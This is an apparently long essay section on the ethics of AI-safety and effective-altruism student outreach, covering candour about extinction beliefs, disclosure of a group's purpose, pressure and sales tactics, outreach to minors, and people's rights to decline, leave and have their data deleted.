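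The essay responds to a line of reasoning that Leahy and Gabe had heard many times. Someone thinks a halt would be best but infeasible, so they advocate something milder. They expect that calling for a halt would make them look extreme and less credible on the milder proposal, so they don't mention that they favor one, while taking care never to state anything false. Leahy and Gabe reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false is lying, whatever the intention and however it feels to the person doing it.

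Leahy and Gabe also argue that the tactic is self-defeating. People praised the scaling policies much more loudly than they called for a halt, so outsiders told Leahy and Gabe that hardly anyone in the field wanted one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could then present a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. Each person who kept quiet to seem respectable helped to keep the range of respectable opinion narrow, and made it harder for anyone else to speak. The same could happen on a campus. If ten organizers each talk only about misuse and bias, a student who fears extinction will assume that they don't, and may be too embarrassed to bring it up.

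The most popular comment under the essay objected to the word "lie". The commenter wrote that people don't generally call withholding a belief a lie, or else they call it a "lie by omission". The commenter thought "mislead" would have been fair, but that "lie" forces the other side to defend a loaded term before the argument has started. The commenter added that advocating a second-best policy isn't dishonest. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere.

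Gabe answered objections of this kind in a sequel. He defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Omission, misdirection and some honest accidents count, because people can misjudge how an audience will take their words. He accepts that lying is sometimes right, as when a murderer asks where your friend is, and that famous people may lie to protect their private lives. He calls someone a liar only if they have a predictable pattern of leaving people worse informed on a given subject. He wants very high standards on matters of human extinction, because people can coordinate only if they know what others really think.

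I don't think this justifies the original accusation. If a person can lie by accident, calling someone a liar no longer implies bad faith, yet the first essay used the phrase "lying for personal gain" and was plainly written to make its readers feel accused. The commenter was right about that. But the underlying test is still a good one for outreach, however "lying" is defined. An organizer should ask what a listener will probably conclude from what was said and left out, and whether the organizer thinks that conclusion is false.

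The minimum wage case passes the test if listeners can tell that $15 is a compromise, and in wage politics they usually can. Newcomers to AI safety lack that background knowledge. When Maya tells them she supports safety reports from AI companies, they will reasonably infer that she thinks the reports would deal with most of the problem. If she doesn't think so, she can support the weaker measure honestly by adding, "I'd go much further, but this is a start."

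### Soares's case for bluntness, and the replies

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argued that candour also works better. He wrote the post shortly before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He thinks listeners pick up on shame, so a speaker who mentions extinction apologetically teaches them to treat it as a fringe idea. In his view, speakers get a better hearing when they treat extinction as a serious and widely shared concern.

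His favourite example is a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still softened their views, and the boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries of their own, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, starting perhaps within three years.

Soares also offers the book's endorsements as evidence. Of the seven national security professionals he and his co-author approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also reports that cold emails to celebrities mostly went unanswered, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. When the forum featured his post, the person who selected it found the argument only moderately convincing, because so much effort had probably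 gone into getting strong quotations, and asked for proper research on which messages work with which audiences. That seems right to me, because praise from people who agreed to read a book is weak evidence of how students walking past a stall will respond.

SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies, is a still weaker example. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to make it explicitly about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to burden a normal industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual paperwork. Each took the veto as support for what he already thought, and Soares grants that the evidence didn't favor either conclusion. A critic in the comments asked who would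 have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. Soares didn't name anyone. He recalled, while warning that this might be hindsight, that he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to have a better effect on the debate.

For outreach, the most useful evidence comes from a PauseAI organizer who described a change of mind in the same comments. The organizer used to think that people who joined over milder concerns would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But this approach didn't work. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer now wants to put the threat of extinction first in everything. When PauseAI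 protested against Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments, the signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care. One campaign's failure to recruit artists doesn't settle the matter, and PauseAI may simply have been bad at campaigning on copyright. But the failure does weaken the assumption that starting with milder concerns at least brings in more people.

Some of the replies to Soares are about how to voice concerns. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought they shouldn't act as if a belief were obvious when the audience doesn't share it, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots and lose the opening to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Shlegeris tries to signal which claims are easier to accept. For example, he considers it easier to accept that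 AI is a very big deal than that an AI might want to take what humans have. Soares accepted most of this. He had used "courage" to refer to the content of what people say, and he thinks people can show it while politely telling a senator that there is no need to agree.

Another commenter noticed that nearly all of Soares's good examples are in the first person, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while the bad ones tend to press the listener to agree, as in "Well we can all agree". I find this the most practical observation in the exchange because it explains how Maya can be blunt without pushing anyone. It also counts against Soares's suggestion to ask a dismissive listener what they think they know that the Nobel laureates don't. That question is hard for a first-year student to answer and gives them little reason to believe anything.

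Doubt about one's own estimates is a more serious difficulty. Soares wants people to set aside whether the risk is 25% or 90% and say that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. Someone who put the risk at 25% replied that they could not honestly say this without explaining what sort of stop they meant, because at that level of risk a badly designed halt could make things worse in many ways. They gave the example of Iranian leftists who said that the Shah's regime must end. The leftists had a point, but a great deal depended on what replaced the regime.

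The reply was that many such people do wish the race would stop, but tell outsiders only that stopping is naive. They leave out the wish, which is what an outsider would most want to know. The doubter agreed that this was an easy mistake, admitted having made it, and now tries to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" before getting to the complications. The two sides therefore largely agree about honesty, though they still disagree about policy. Candour requires people to report the belief they have, including its uncertainty, without rounding it up. Somebody at 25% needs two sentences to do that where Soares would need one. One commenter who thought the book's title was false still agreed with Soares that people should be honest about their beliefs.

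The other main reason for restraint is to build coalitions. Some people will never accept that AI threatens extinction but will support a modest measure against it, and a campaigner who insists on the whole argument may lose them. One person replied that this is normal politics, and that people can demand one thing while also supporting a weaker one. Soares doesn't object to that, and suggests telling a sceptical senator that they can work together where their interests overlap. He objects to people who discuss only AI-assisted bioweapons in the meeting, without mentioning superintelligence, and come back a year later to say that everyone is about to die. Allies don't need to share reasons, but they are entitled to know that their reasons differ. A student group has less excuse than a lobbyist for withholding its reasons, since it isn't trying to pass a bill.

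### How the Center for Applied Rationality declared its purpose

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, ran workshops that taught thinking skills. Several supporters understood it to be "cause-neutral", meaning that it did not favour any particular problem. Salamon (2016) announced on 3 December, in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, that CFAR cared about AI safety in particular and would concentrate on improving the thinking of the fairly small number of people who worked on AI risks.

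Anna Salamon's announcement for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) deliberately treated purpose and belief differently. CFAR would state its purpose but try not to push its own opinions about AI strategy, on the grounds that making AI safe is a research problem and nobody yet had opinions worth copying. A footnote explained that "we believe" described how the organization was acting and did not commit each member of staff, just as a promise by CFAR to give someone a T-shirt is not a promise from every employee. Student groups could do the same. Their members disagree about the risk, so a single official estimate would misrepresent some of them, but a group can state its purpose and let members speak for themselves about the risk.

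Some supporters who shared the concern about AI wanted CFAR to stay neutral so as not to scare off people wary of the subject. Salamon's *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), posted nine days later, responded with a set of commitments. Staff would include information that participants would want from their own point of view, even if CFAR thought it misleading or likely to lead them to the wrong conclusion. They would introduce participants to skilled thinkers of any opinion. And they should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the method.

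Maya can apply that last test to her dinner invitation by asking whether the student would still come if he knew that she had marked him out as a future researcher. If he would, she loses nothing by telling him, and if he wouldn't, she has been relying on his ignorance. The test may be too strict for small things. The Harvard founder booked a fancy room to make meetings feel legitimate, which probably works a little less well on people who know the reason, but few people would call it a serious wrong.

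Salamon also admitted to having "goofed this up" in the past, most notably with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization. She attributed most such lapses to poor planning rather than scheming, like promising a friend a project by Tuesday and not delivering. That is believable, and it suggests that a group can come to misdescribe itself without anyone deciding to deceive, for example when the mission changes in staff conversations and nobody updates the website.

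The announcement put off some donors. One, a lawyer who worked on homelessness, expected to stop giving, and argued that an organization devoted to AI risk would be tempted to teach only the reasoning methods that made AI risk look important. Another had long suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes, had given less because of it, and now would not give "even 1 cent". Others were relieved and meant to keep donating. A participant commenting on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* had been willing to attend a workshop partly because CFAR was, or at least pretended to be, separate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization with which it shared staff and offices.

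I think people like these donors and this participant have the strongest claim to disclosure, even though its opponents could cite them as proof that it drives supporters away. The donors who left had been paying for something CFAR no longer intended to be, and the participant had relied on a separation that was weaker than it looked.

A group can also state its purpose and still be misunderstood. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* complained about phrases such as "original seeing" and "double crux", and one pointed out that "existential risk" and "AI safety" were never defined. The announcement's title misled people as well. At least one reader took it to mean that the new focus was simply AI safety, and the lawyer thought CFAR would now work on nothing else, although Salamon had said that workshops for a wider public would continue. A student group can avoid most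 of these problems by testing its description on someone who has never heard of the field.

A public statement does not guarantee that staff will tell each participant what they want from that person. A former colleague later alleged that several people on CFAR's staff in both 2017 and 2025 had agendas, about AI and other things, that they often did not make explicit to participants. Salamon disagreed, and said that when she had a recruiting aim relevant to a particular participant, she had generally shared it with them. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the 2016 posts don't show what staff told people in private.

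## Limits on pressure and sales techniques

Suppose Maya has told a student what her group is for, who pays her, and that she hopes he will make a career in AI safety. She could still pressure him by reciting a pitch someone else designed to win recruits, keeping notes on him without his knowledge, or being noticeably warmer in the weeks when he agrees with her. Critics have proposed rules against such methods, mostly in arguments about EA clubs.

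### Scripts, records and friendship

In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, Theo Hawking (2022) described being put off by a university EA group as a new student, despite having known about EA for years. The group advertised walks with a committee member who would talk about EA and give career advice. All the student societies were trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard, and other students said confidently that it wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. Hawking's view changed later after talking to older members of the movement, who were interesting and never tried to convince anyone.

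Some organizers introduced newcomers to EA by reading out a prepared speech. A friend of Hawking's would "run far" from anyone who tried to recruit him that way, even if the group's beliefs seemed harmless. Museum guides and charity fundraisers use scripts too, but someone in a one-to-one conversation assumes that the other person is saying what they think and will respond to what they hear, and a recited pitch meets neither expectation. One commenter could imagine few worse signals to a bright, curious person than an organizer who couldn't answer an objection the newcomer had just thought of. Stopping to check the script for an answer might be worse. An organizer can easily get consent for a script by saying, "I'll give you our standard introduction, and then you can ask me anything." A lecture hardly needs the warning, because the audience knows that the speaker prepared it.

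Committees also recorded details of one-to-one conversations in a contact database, often called a CRM after the software that sales teams use to track customers. They did not always ask first, and Hawking found that they were surprised anyone would mind. A commenter who thought the databases useful wanted groups to be open about them, asking people which opportunities they'd like to hear about, telling them that the group would keep the answers, and deleting the answers on request. This works well for what a student volunteers, such as an interest in policy internships, but less well for what an organizer adds afterwards. If Maya would be embarrassed to show a student his entry, she doesn't have his consent for it. A student who agreed to let the group "keep in touch", for example, has not agreed to being recorded as "persuadable, invite to dinner".

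Hawking objected to giving people things they want in return for stating a belief, not to free pizza at a discussion group. If students sense that they will get respect and friends only by saying that AI safety is important, some will say it for that reason. This is bad for the students and misleads the organizers, who will count lonely students as convinced.

A former organizer recalled a blunter version in a comment on *EA as a tree of questions*, a 2025 post about talking to newcomers. On a call in 2015 or 2016, an adviser to student groups told organizers to encourage students to tie their self-worth to how committed they were to EA. The organizer thought the adviser worked for CEA but wasn't sure. This is one person's memory of a call about ten years earlier, so it can't show that the advice was common. But the advice is clearly a form of pressure, because a student who ties their self-worth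 to their commitment can't change their mind about the cause without thinking less of themselves.

The same bargain can arise without anyone intending it. Jessica McCurdy, who worked on CEA's team for university groups, published the team's advice to new organizers. They were advised to build genuine friendships, but also to spend most of their time on the members most willing to act on EA ideas, roughly in proportion to the good those members might do. Each piece of advice is sensible, but an organizer who follows both will see less of a friend who starts to have doubts, and the friend will notice. It would help to keep some of the group's social life open to people whatever they think of its ideas.

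### The creepiness test

Hawking's rule of thumb is that a group shouldn't do something if many people would find it creepy on learning of it. Because organizers get used to their own methods, Hawking advised them to describe any new one to a few friends outside EA before trying it. CFAR's test, described earlier, was whether a method would work less well if people knew about it. Hawking's is about how people would feel, so the two can give different answers. For example, a contact database might work just as well after students learned of it but still offend them.

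Free books are an example of a harmless practice that looks odd. EA groups gave away a great many, and an organizer in Cambridge heard from outsiders that books by the movement's longstanding members felt like doctrine. Somebody told the London group in 2018 that the giveaways made it look like a cult handing out Bibles. But another commenter had picked up more than 50 books at college events, including the complete works of Adam Smith, and didn't find EA unusual. A newcomer in their late thirties praised the books as the opposite of what Hawking described, because the giver in effect told people to go away and read. Someone reading alone can put the book down, and nobody is watching for signs of agreement. Applying the test strictly might therefore end one of the gentlest methods a group has. The Boston group compromised by lending the books.

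In a talk at an EA conference in 2023, McCurdy gave an example of the reverse, a harmful practice that looks normal. A fictional student, Skeptical Serena, asks whether anyone can really predict the long-run consequences of an action and, if not, whether randomized trials are any use. Zealous Zack, the organizer, replies confidently that even 20-year studies show that the work succeeds. Serena points out that no study can measure all the effects, but Zack has already moved on to someone else because he wants to talk to as many people as possible. Serena leaves thinking that nobody took her argument seriously, and that impression may last even if she hears better answers later. The group fills up with people who are agreeable and easily persuaded.

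The test misses Zack because the damage comes from whom he neglects. Nobody would call him creepy. He looks like a busy student at a busy stall, and he would look the same if he announced that he was trying to talk to everyone. The test works better on the adviser's idea about self-worth, but only if the organizer describes the practice honestly, including its purpose. If Maya asks her friends whether it is creepy to tell a student "I'm impressed by how seriously you take this", they will say no unless she adds that she says it to make him feel worthless without the cause.

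A more awkward objection is that the feeling of creepiness may be accurate. One commenter on Hawking's essay thought that people recoil from free books and career advice because they reason that a group investing so much in them must want a lot in return, and that "they're basically correct about that". If the group stops offering these things but still wants people to devote their careers to its cause, it has only removed a useful warning. Another commenter suggested ways to seem less like a cult, such as steering beginners away from talk of immortality through computer simulation and mentioning one's other friends and commitments. These suggestions had the same weakness. Someone replied that if members really were drifting away from friends and family, the group should resist it for the members' own sake as well as for appearances.

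The test is therefore most useful as a warning. When a practice fails it, the organizer should find out what people object to. They may want to be told about the practice, to be asked first, or never to have it done to them at all. The group has to stop only in the last case.

### Targets, tired organizers and thin evidence

Hawking blamed the pressure on groups' practice of measuring success by their number of highly engaged members, meaning people who let the movement's ideas guide large decisions such as choosing a career. Those who set this target also wanted members to think well and work well together, but a student who had discovered EA a few months earlier heard only that there should be more such members by the end of the year. One organizer admitted to Hawking that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make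 those moves.

Hawking invented two students to show the target's effect. Alice has met plenty of people with strange and clever theories. At her first session she disputes some assumptions, and the facilitators thank her but keep relying on those assumptions. Bob is aimless and half hopes that someone will tell him what to do with his life. He finds the arguments thrilling but doesn't know how he would tell if they were wrong. An organizer who needs more committed members will spend time with Bob rather than Alice, and over several years the movement ends up with more people like Bob and fewer like Alice. The organizers won't notice, because people who leave seldom explain why.

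The argument is weaker for AI safety than for EA in general, as Hawking partly conceded. Hawking accepted that one person working on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who mildly approve of it, which makes it reasonable to count committed people. But Hawking replied that a few researchers do most of the good, and that they reason unusually well and are likely to resemble Alice. That may be true, but Hawking gave no evidence.

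James, of the Global Challenges Project, agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice to organizers but doubted Hawking's diagnosis. He thought most student organizers had only a few hours a week alongside their degrees, so they talked to people who already agreed, which was easier, and lacked the time or patience for people who didn't. He considered CEA's measure of engagement vague and had not met organizers who were straining to raise it, though he asked for examples to the contrary. He found most groups small, "somewhat chaotically run" and not very good at optimizing anything. If he is right, the remedy would be to give groups more money and help, so that organizers have time for people who don't already agree.

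James had an interest in that conclusion, since his organization did outreach itself. By May 2024 it was running a three-day workshop, where Lucy and Josh met the organizers who inspired them to start a group in Vancouver (*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*). His explanation is still plausible for 2022, but it fits paid organizers less well, because they have the time and may also have a grant to renew. Some pressure seems to need neither his explanation nor a financial one. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former Columbia organizer recalls feeling like a failure for convincing nobody at a retreat, despite knowing that convincing people was not necessarily the goal.

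James also offered organizers advice drawn from having done outreach badly. EA had seemed so obviously right to him that he couldn't see why others disagreed, and he argued with them to little effect. He now thinks organizers should make sure people get the chance to hear the ideas, and that it's not an organizer's job to make anyone agree. Accepting this makes it easier to help people think. He wanted organizers to check how their methods look to outsiders, but had no firm view on databases or free books, which he thought groups could handle well or badly.

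Other commenters doubted how much Hawking had shown. The essay rested on the experiences of Hawking and a few friends, and one commenter pointed out that anybody could invent a Cindy and a Dennis to counter Alice and Bob, with the independent sceptic joining EA and the aimless believer going to the next stall. The Cambridge organizer reported that helpers at a neighbouring freshers' fair table had overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult just after leaving the EA stall. The organizer estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people had passed through, and that these groups made up 1 to 2 per cent of them. But most of those people may never have stopped at the EA stall or said anything within earshot, so the share of the stall's visitors who thought EA was a cult could have been much higher. The sceptical commenter didn't want to change course because of a few sarcastic teenagers, and would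 rather have heard from capable people who had considered EA carefully and turned it down.

A commenter from Rethink Priorities, a research organization, said that EA members often mistook their friends' opinions for everyone's, and called for proper surveys. Surveys could settle Hawking's main claim, still unproven, that pressure drives away the best recruits. They matter much less to whether an organizer should ask before recording a conversation, because a student is entitled to be asked even if secret notes turn out to be excellent for recruitment.

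### An offer, not persuasion

The older maxim that outreach is an offer, not persuasion, comes from a list of lessons for other organizers by Flídr and Aung, who had led the EA groups at Harvard and Oxford. They warned that most of the list came from accumulated anecdotes. The list still caught on, and O'Keefe's *A Vision for Harvard EA, 2018–19* included it among the texts that members should read first.

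Flídr and Aung were mainly worried about accuracy. Organizers who try to persuade as many people as possible adjust the message to suit each audience, so people come away with a diluted or garbled version. It is better to present the ideas accurately and let people decide whether they are interested. Aung judged an event by how well it helped audience members know whether EA interested them. Many of Oxford's speaker events failed this test, as did a fundraising campaign. A talk can pass even if half the audience never returns, but excitement and mailing-list signups are not enough to pass.

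The maxim allows organizers to approach people first. Flídr and Aung also told them to invite people for coffee or a walk, and to send each one a few relevant links afterwards. When an organizer from a German group wondered whether such meetings felt weird, another commenter suggested writing from the group's official address, explaining that the group did this with all newcomers, and saying in advance that the conversation would be about EA. All of that is good practice. The same commenter advised organizers not to feel that they had an agenda, and to behave as if they were getting to know a friend better. That advice is fine for organizers who have no agenda, but those who do have one would be hiding it.

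Another commenter replied that the right amount of persuasion depends on how many people would be interested without it and how many more it would add, which the maxim takes for granted. Suppose a plain leaflet would attract 10 of the 1,000 students who pass a stall. If most people like the ideas at once and the best possible pitch would attract only 12, the group loses little by sticking to the leaflet. But if the pitch would attract 100, because the ideas sound off-putting until someone explains them well, then by following the maxim the group would miss 90 people who might have been glad to come.

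It also matters who the extra 90 are. They might have joined because of a flattering description and never really accept the ideas. They might be no different from the first 10, and have been put off only by an accident of wording or an association with science fiction. Or they might improve the group, as in the commenter's example of women and minorities who stay away because of how a group presents itself, but who could improve its thinking if they came. A movement that is short of people also has more reason to persuade than one that can't train those it has. The commenter suspected that slogans about outreach arose in response to such shortages, but kept circulating after the shortage had changed.

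This is a good argument about how hard to try, but it doesn't settle which methods are acceptable, because "persuasion" covers both explaining an idea better and leaving out the parts people dislike. Maya can rewrite a confusing leaflet five times and test it on her flatmates without wronging anybody. Reaching a hundred recruits would not justify a leaflet that hides what the group wants, even if the hundredth would not come otherwise.

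There is little data on how well outreach techniques work. *Your outreach is written for people who already agree with you*, a post by a marketer who builds sales funnels, argues that effective altruism (EA) does badly with outsiders. It cites survey data showing that active members had disproportionately come through a friend, a local group or the careers organization 80,000 Hours, while the public mostly heard of EA through the media and rarely got involved. That could mean that personal persuasion works, or equally that people with friends in EA were already the sort who would like it.

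Felix Dorn, a communications professional, rejected the choice between persuading and informing. Dorn saw no point in giving newcomers an accurate picture of EA, "warts and all", because at that stage they only want to know whether it can help them have an impact, and nobody will listen to a message that isn't simple. Dorn is right that a stall is the wrong place for a history of the movement's failings. But a short description can still be accurate, and newcomers who don't ask about those failings may care about them a lot after giving up a summer for EA.

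Whether a stock answer at a stall is acceptable depends on why the organizer gives it. *EA as a tree of questions* suggested meeting one sceptical challenge by cheerfully agreeing that the current tools are imperfect and inviting the student to a meeting, on the grounds that a serious discussion of the point made a bad first conversation if the aim was to get people to join. The former organizer who remembered the advice about self-worth objected that a passer-by would think, "Oh, so you're trying to work me." Maya can tell a student that she is putting off a question because the answer takes an hour. But if she puts it off because an honest answer might lose her a recruit, she is doing what Zack did, though more politely.

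The same commenter argued that treating people as equals also works better, and cited the psychologist Kurt Lewin's wartime attempts to get American women to cook with animal organs. Ten per cent of the women who heard a persuasive lecture did so, compared with 52 per cent of those whom Lewin's team invited to work on the problem together. Among women who had never cooked organs before, the figures were 0 and 29 per cent. But Lewin's discussion groups also ended with a show of hands on who would try the meat that week. A promise in front of one's neighbours is a form of pressure, which may explain part of the difference.

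### What CEA told new organizers

CEA included much of this thinking in its training. McCurdy wrote that CEA told new groups at the opening session of its University Group Accelerator Program that outreach was an opportunity to share, not a recruitment drive. It also told organizers not to market too aggressively, use guilt to get people to act, or use "sales funnel" tactics on people who were drifting away. It advised them to resist the urge to evangelize, which is common in people who have just discovered EA and can't believe that everyone else is doing so little. Much of the wording came from a presentation by James's organization, the Global Challenges Project, which had therefore helped write the official advice on the faults Hawking complained of.

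The rule against guilt is hard to apply because some true statements make people feel guilty. An organizer does nothing wrong by saying that a donation could save a child's life, or that few people work on a danger that threatens everyone, even if the listener feels uncomfortable. It becomes a guilt trip when the organizer uses that discomfort in place of a reason, for example if a student doubts the evidence and the organizer responds by asking him how he will feel if he does nothing.

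The advice gave mostly practical reasons. Pushiness alienates people, and attendance is a poor measure because free snacks will raise it. These reasons are likely to convince ambitious organizers, but they don't rule out pushiness where it works. A commenter thought organizers already erred towards too much humility, because newcomers who ask "what about X?" often want to know what EA thinks about X, and there may be a clear answer. Giving a clear answer is compatible with the rule. Maya can tell a student firmly that she thinks his favourite plan won't work, as long as she gives her reasons and doesn't mind if he leaves unconvinced.

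In her 2023 talk, McCurdy also warned against the opposite mistake. Her character Overly Open Otis agrees to spend the group's time on whatever cause has touched a member personally, which gives a false idea of EA. Another character, Exclusionary Enid, dismisses a student who wants to prevent war between great powers because she has privately decided that he can't reason. McCurdy admitted that she based the talk on anecdotes from years of working with organizers, and she thought her worry about the risks had by then made her too unenthusiastic about student groups.

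### Urgent appeals

An organizer who believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years puts pressure on people by saying so, however gently. Few proposals address such appeals specifically, and those that do are informal. The closest to a rule came out of an argument over the phrase "Pascal's mugging". Hawking had written that some presentations of existential risk resembled this thought experiment, in which a stranger demands your money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying.

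One commenter, trying to explain what Hawking meant, described a speaker who invokes enormous moral stakes to make people change their lives drastically. This can be legitimate, because the stakes may be real, but the commenter thought it becomes wrong when social pressure forces people to accept the premise. Another commenter objected that the phrase properly refers to tiny probabilities, and that most people worried about AI don't think the probability is tiny. The objection is correct, and it makes the explanation more useful for AI safety. If Maya puts the risk at one in three, she isn't asking anyone to bet on a remote chance, but she must avoid making it embarrassing to ask how she got the number.

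James recommended patience because outreach feels so important that organizers hurry, and hurry leads to sloppy reasoning or even deceit. He contrasted a patient person, who explains ideas carefully, with a hurried one, who aims to persuade. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, written by Vancouver organizers, reports that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments about AI risk. An organizer who expects disaster in three years will find that pace hard to accept. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises favouring skilled researchers, which at least avoids rushing beginners.

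Beginners who feel rushed can lose a lot. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, written by an organizer at the University of Chicago, reports the impression that the students most serious about short timelines tend to drop out of college. The organizer thought short timelines much less likely than most other organizers did, so a student's sense of how much time is left may depend on which organizer they meet. An organizer who tells a newcomer that time is short should therefore add that others in the field disagree, and shouldn't ask in the same conversation for any decision that is hard to reverse.

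### People under 18

According to the forum's index page *Effective altruism outreach in schools*, Catherine Low compiled reports in 2019 on projects to interest students aged 13 to 18 in EA. These included workshops by Students for High-Impact Charity, which had announced that March that it would suspend its outreach. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued that people had given up too soon, because the attempts had been short, hadn't selected their audience, and would probably have failed with university students too. At a workshop he ran for fairly new members, about two-thirds recalled hearing of EA before they were 18.

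Shlegeris listed as an advantage that younger people might be easier to convert, because they have lower standards for whether a recruiter is knowledgeable or interesting. This is a much better reason to hold back than to recruit them. He also listed several dangers. Thinking about AI risk sometimes disorients people, and the young may be more vulnerable to it. They might drop the intellectual hobbies that would have made them better thinkers, and more programmes would bring a risk of abuse.

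Commenters thought Shlegeris had treated abuse too briefly. One pointed out that a summer programme he mentioned had failed to protect its participants from someone later credibly accused of serious abuse, and wanted firm assurance that people had learned from this before anyone ran more such programmes. Another had attended the same programme at 17 and found it hugely valuable, but thought outreach to schoolchildren was more ethically questionable than outreach to students. Someone answered that teenagers will absorb values from somewhere anyway. Commenters replied that people are expected to give more of their lives to EA than to most sets of values, and that few teenagers otherwise meet such strong and deliberate influence.

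According to another comment, apparent success can be misleading because good pupils work hard to make authority figures like them, and may enthusiastically endorse an adult's views without holding them very strongly. It is also unclear whether recruiters gain much by starting early. In the 2019 EA Survey, people who first got involved at about 20 reported the most engagement on average. Those who started at 15 or 16 reported somewhat less, though there were too few of them to be sure.

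In December 2021, CEA's community health team asked anyone running or planning a programme for high school students to get in touch so that it could give advice. The team had no power to refuse a programme. It recognized that the work carried extra risks, but thought they didn't normally justify significantly changing, delaying or shrinking a project.

PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* sets binding rules for the campaign's organizers, volunteers and participants, at events and online. Anyone under 18 needs written consent from a parent or guardian to attend in person. No adult may call or message a minor one-to-one without a parent or guardian knowing, and disappearing messages are forbidden. Photographs need separate written consent. All concerns must go to a designated person, and penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. The protocol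 also promises an independent contact for complaints involving the designated person or the leadership, but lists the name as "to be confirmed".

These rules protect children from dangerous adults, and they limit secret recruitment as a side effect, since much pressure depends on private conversation. They don't limit what an adult may say. An organizer with a signed form and other people in the room could tell a 14-year-old that everyone will probably be dead in five years and ask her to give up her weekends to the campaign, without breaking any of the rules. Consent forms could also do little about videos. One commenter on Shlegeris's post, who had 35,000 followers on TikTok, recommended the platform as a way to reach 16-year-olds who watch mathematics videos in their spare time.

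Another commenter, concerned mainly about EA's reputation, asked Shlegeris what the parents would think. Parents might organize against a group that led their children to give away pocket money or change their career plans. The question is also a good, stricter version of Hawking's test for outreach to children. A 19-year-old student can decide for himself whether he minds a method once he learns of it, but for a child, the organizer should be willing to describe the method to the parents beforehand, including what the organizer hopes the child will do.

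## Letting people decline and leave

Respect for exit is the rule that people should be able to turn down an invitation, leave a group or drop a belief without losing anything except the activity itself. A student who knew exactly what Maya's group wanted and felt no pressure to join may still find six months later that leaving would be awkward. He might refuse a dinner, stop answering messages, ask the group to delete its notes on him, or resign as a course facilitator. He might also decide that AI isn't very dangerous after all and hope to keep his friends in the group. A group that makes invitations easy to refuse can still make it very hard for him to change his mind.

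### Refusals and unanswered messages

People should be able to decline an invitation by just saying no. Organizers shouldn't ask why, because if a student says he has an essay due, the organizer can respond by suggesting the Thursday meeting instead. When the Harvard founder asked members to report absences, he made not attending something they had to explain. That may suit a small research team whose members have agreed to it, but not a club that anyone can drop into.

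Silence is harder to interpret. McCurdy wrote that CEA told new organizers to accept that some people will leave, since some will decide the core ideas make no sense to them. If someone has stopped coming and the organizer has reached out "a few times", it is "possibly best" to accept that they have lost interest. She added that some people are only busy for a while and come back later.

This is sensible but loose. A few messages could mean two or five, and in a group with three organizers, each might send a few. A stricter rule would limit the whole group to two messages, with the second telling the student that it is the last and that they are welcome back at any time. That would be enough for the busy student too. The allowance covers only students who haven't replied, so the group wouldn't keep messaging someone who has said no.

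CEA also asked organizers to notice who had stopped coming, in case women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were leaving for reasons unrelated to the ideas. Organizers can often tell from who still attends, without questioning anyone who has left. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* suggested offering pizza to people who had quit the introductory course in exchange for feedback. A single offer seems fine, provided that nobody uses the meeting to persuade them to return.

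### Deleting the record

A student's details can stay in the contact database for years after the student loses interest. The commenter who wanted groups to show or delete these records on request also wanted groups to use the records only to send people opportunities, events and reading they would like. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union already requires much of this, even of small clubs.

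People in Britain have an absolute right to stop an organization using their data for direct marketing, according to *Right to object*, guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. Direct marketing includes promoting a cause as well as selling things. An objection can be spoken, so a student who asks Maya at a bus stop to take him off the list has made a valid one. *Privacy and data protection in direct marketing*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, says organizations must tell people about this right when first contacting them.

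The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data* says that organizations must stop using a person's data for marketing, including profiling, as soon as they receive the person's objection. A note reading "persuadable, invite to dinner" looks a lot like profiling. The ICO's *The right to object to the use of your data* gives organizations a month to respond to objections in general, or up to three months in some cases. If they refuse, they must explain why and tell the person how to complain.

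The right to deletion has more conditions. The European Commission says people can have their data deleted if an organization no longer needs it or is processing it unlawfully, and the ICO's *Your right to get your data deleted* adds that they can if they have objected to its use for marketing. Under the commenter's version, the student would only have to ask, but someone who has left a club will usually meet one of the legal conditions. The law also covers what organizers write about members, while the commenter discussed only what members volunteer about themselves.

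The United States has no comparable general federal law, so the commenter's proposal would add something new for the many groups there. The ICO has been reviewing its guidance since a new data law passed in June 2025, so British groups should check the current rules.

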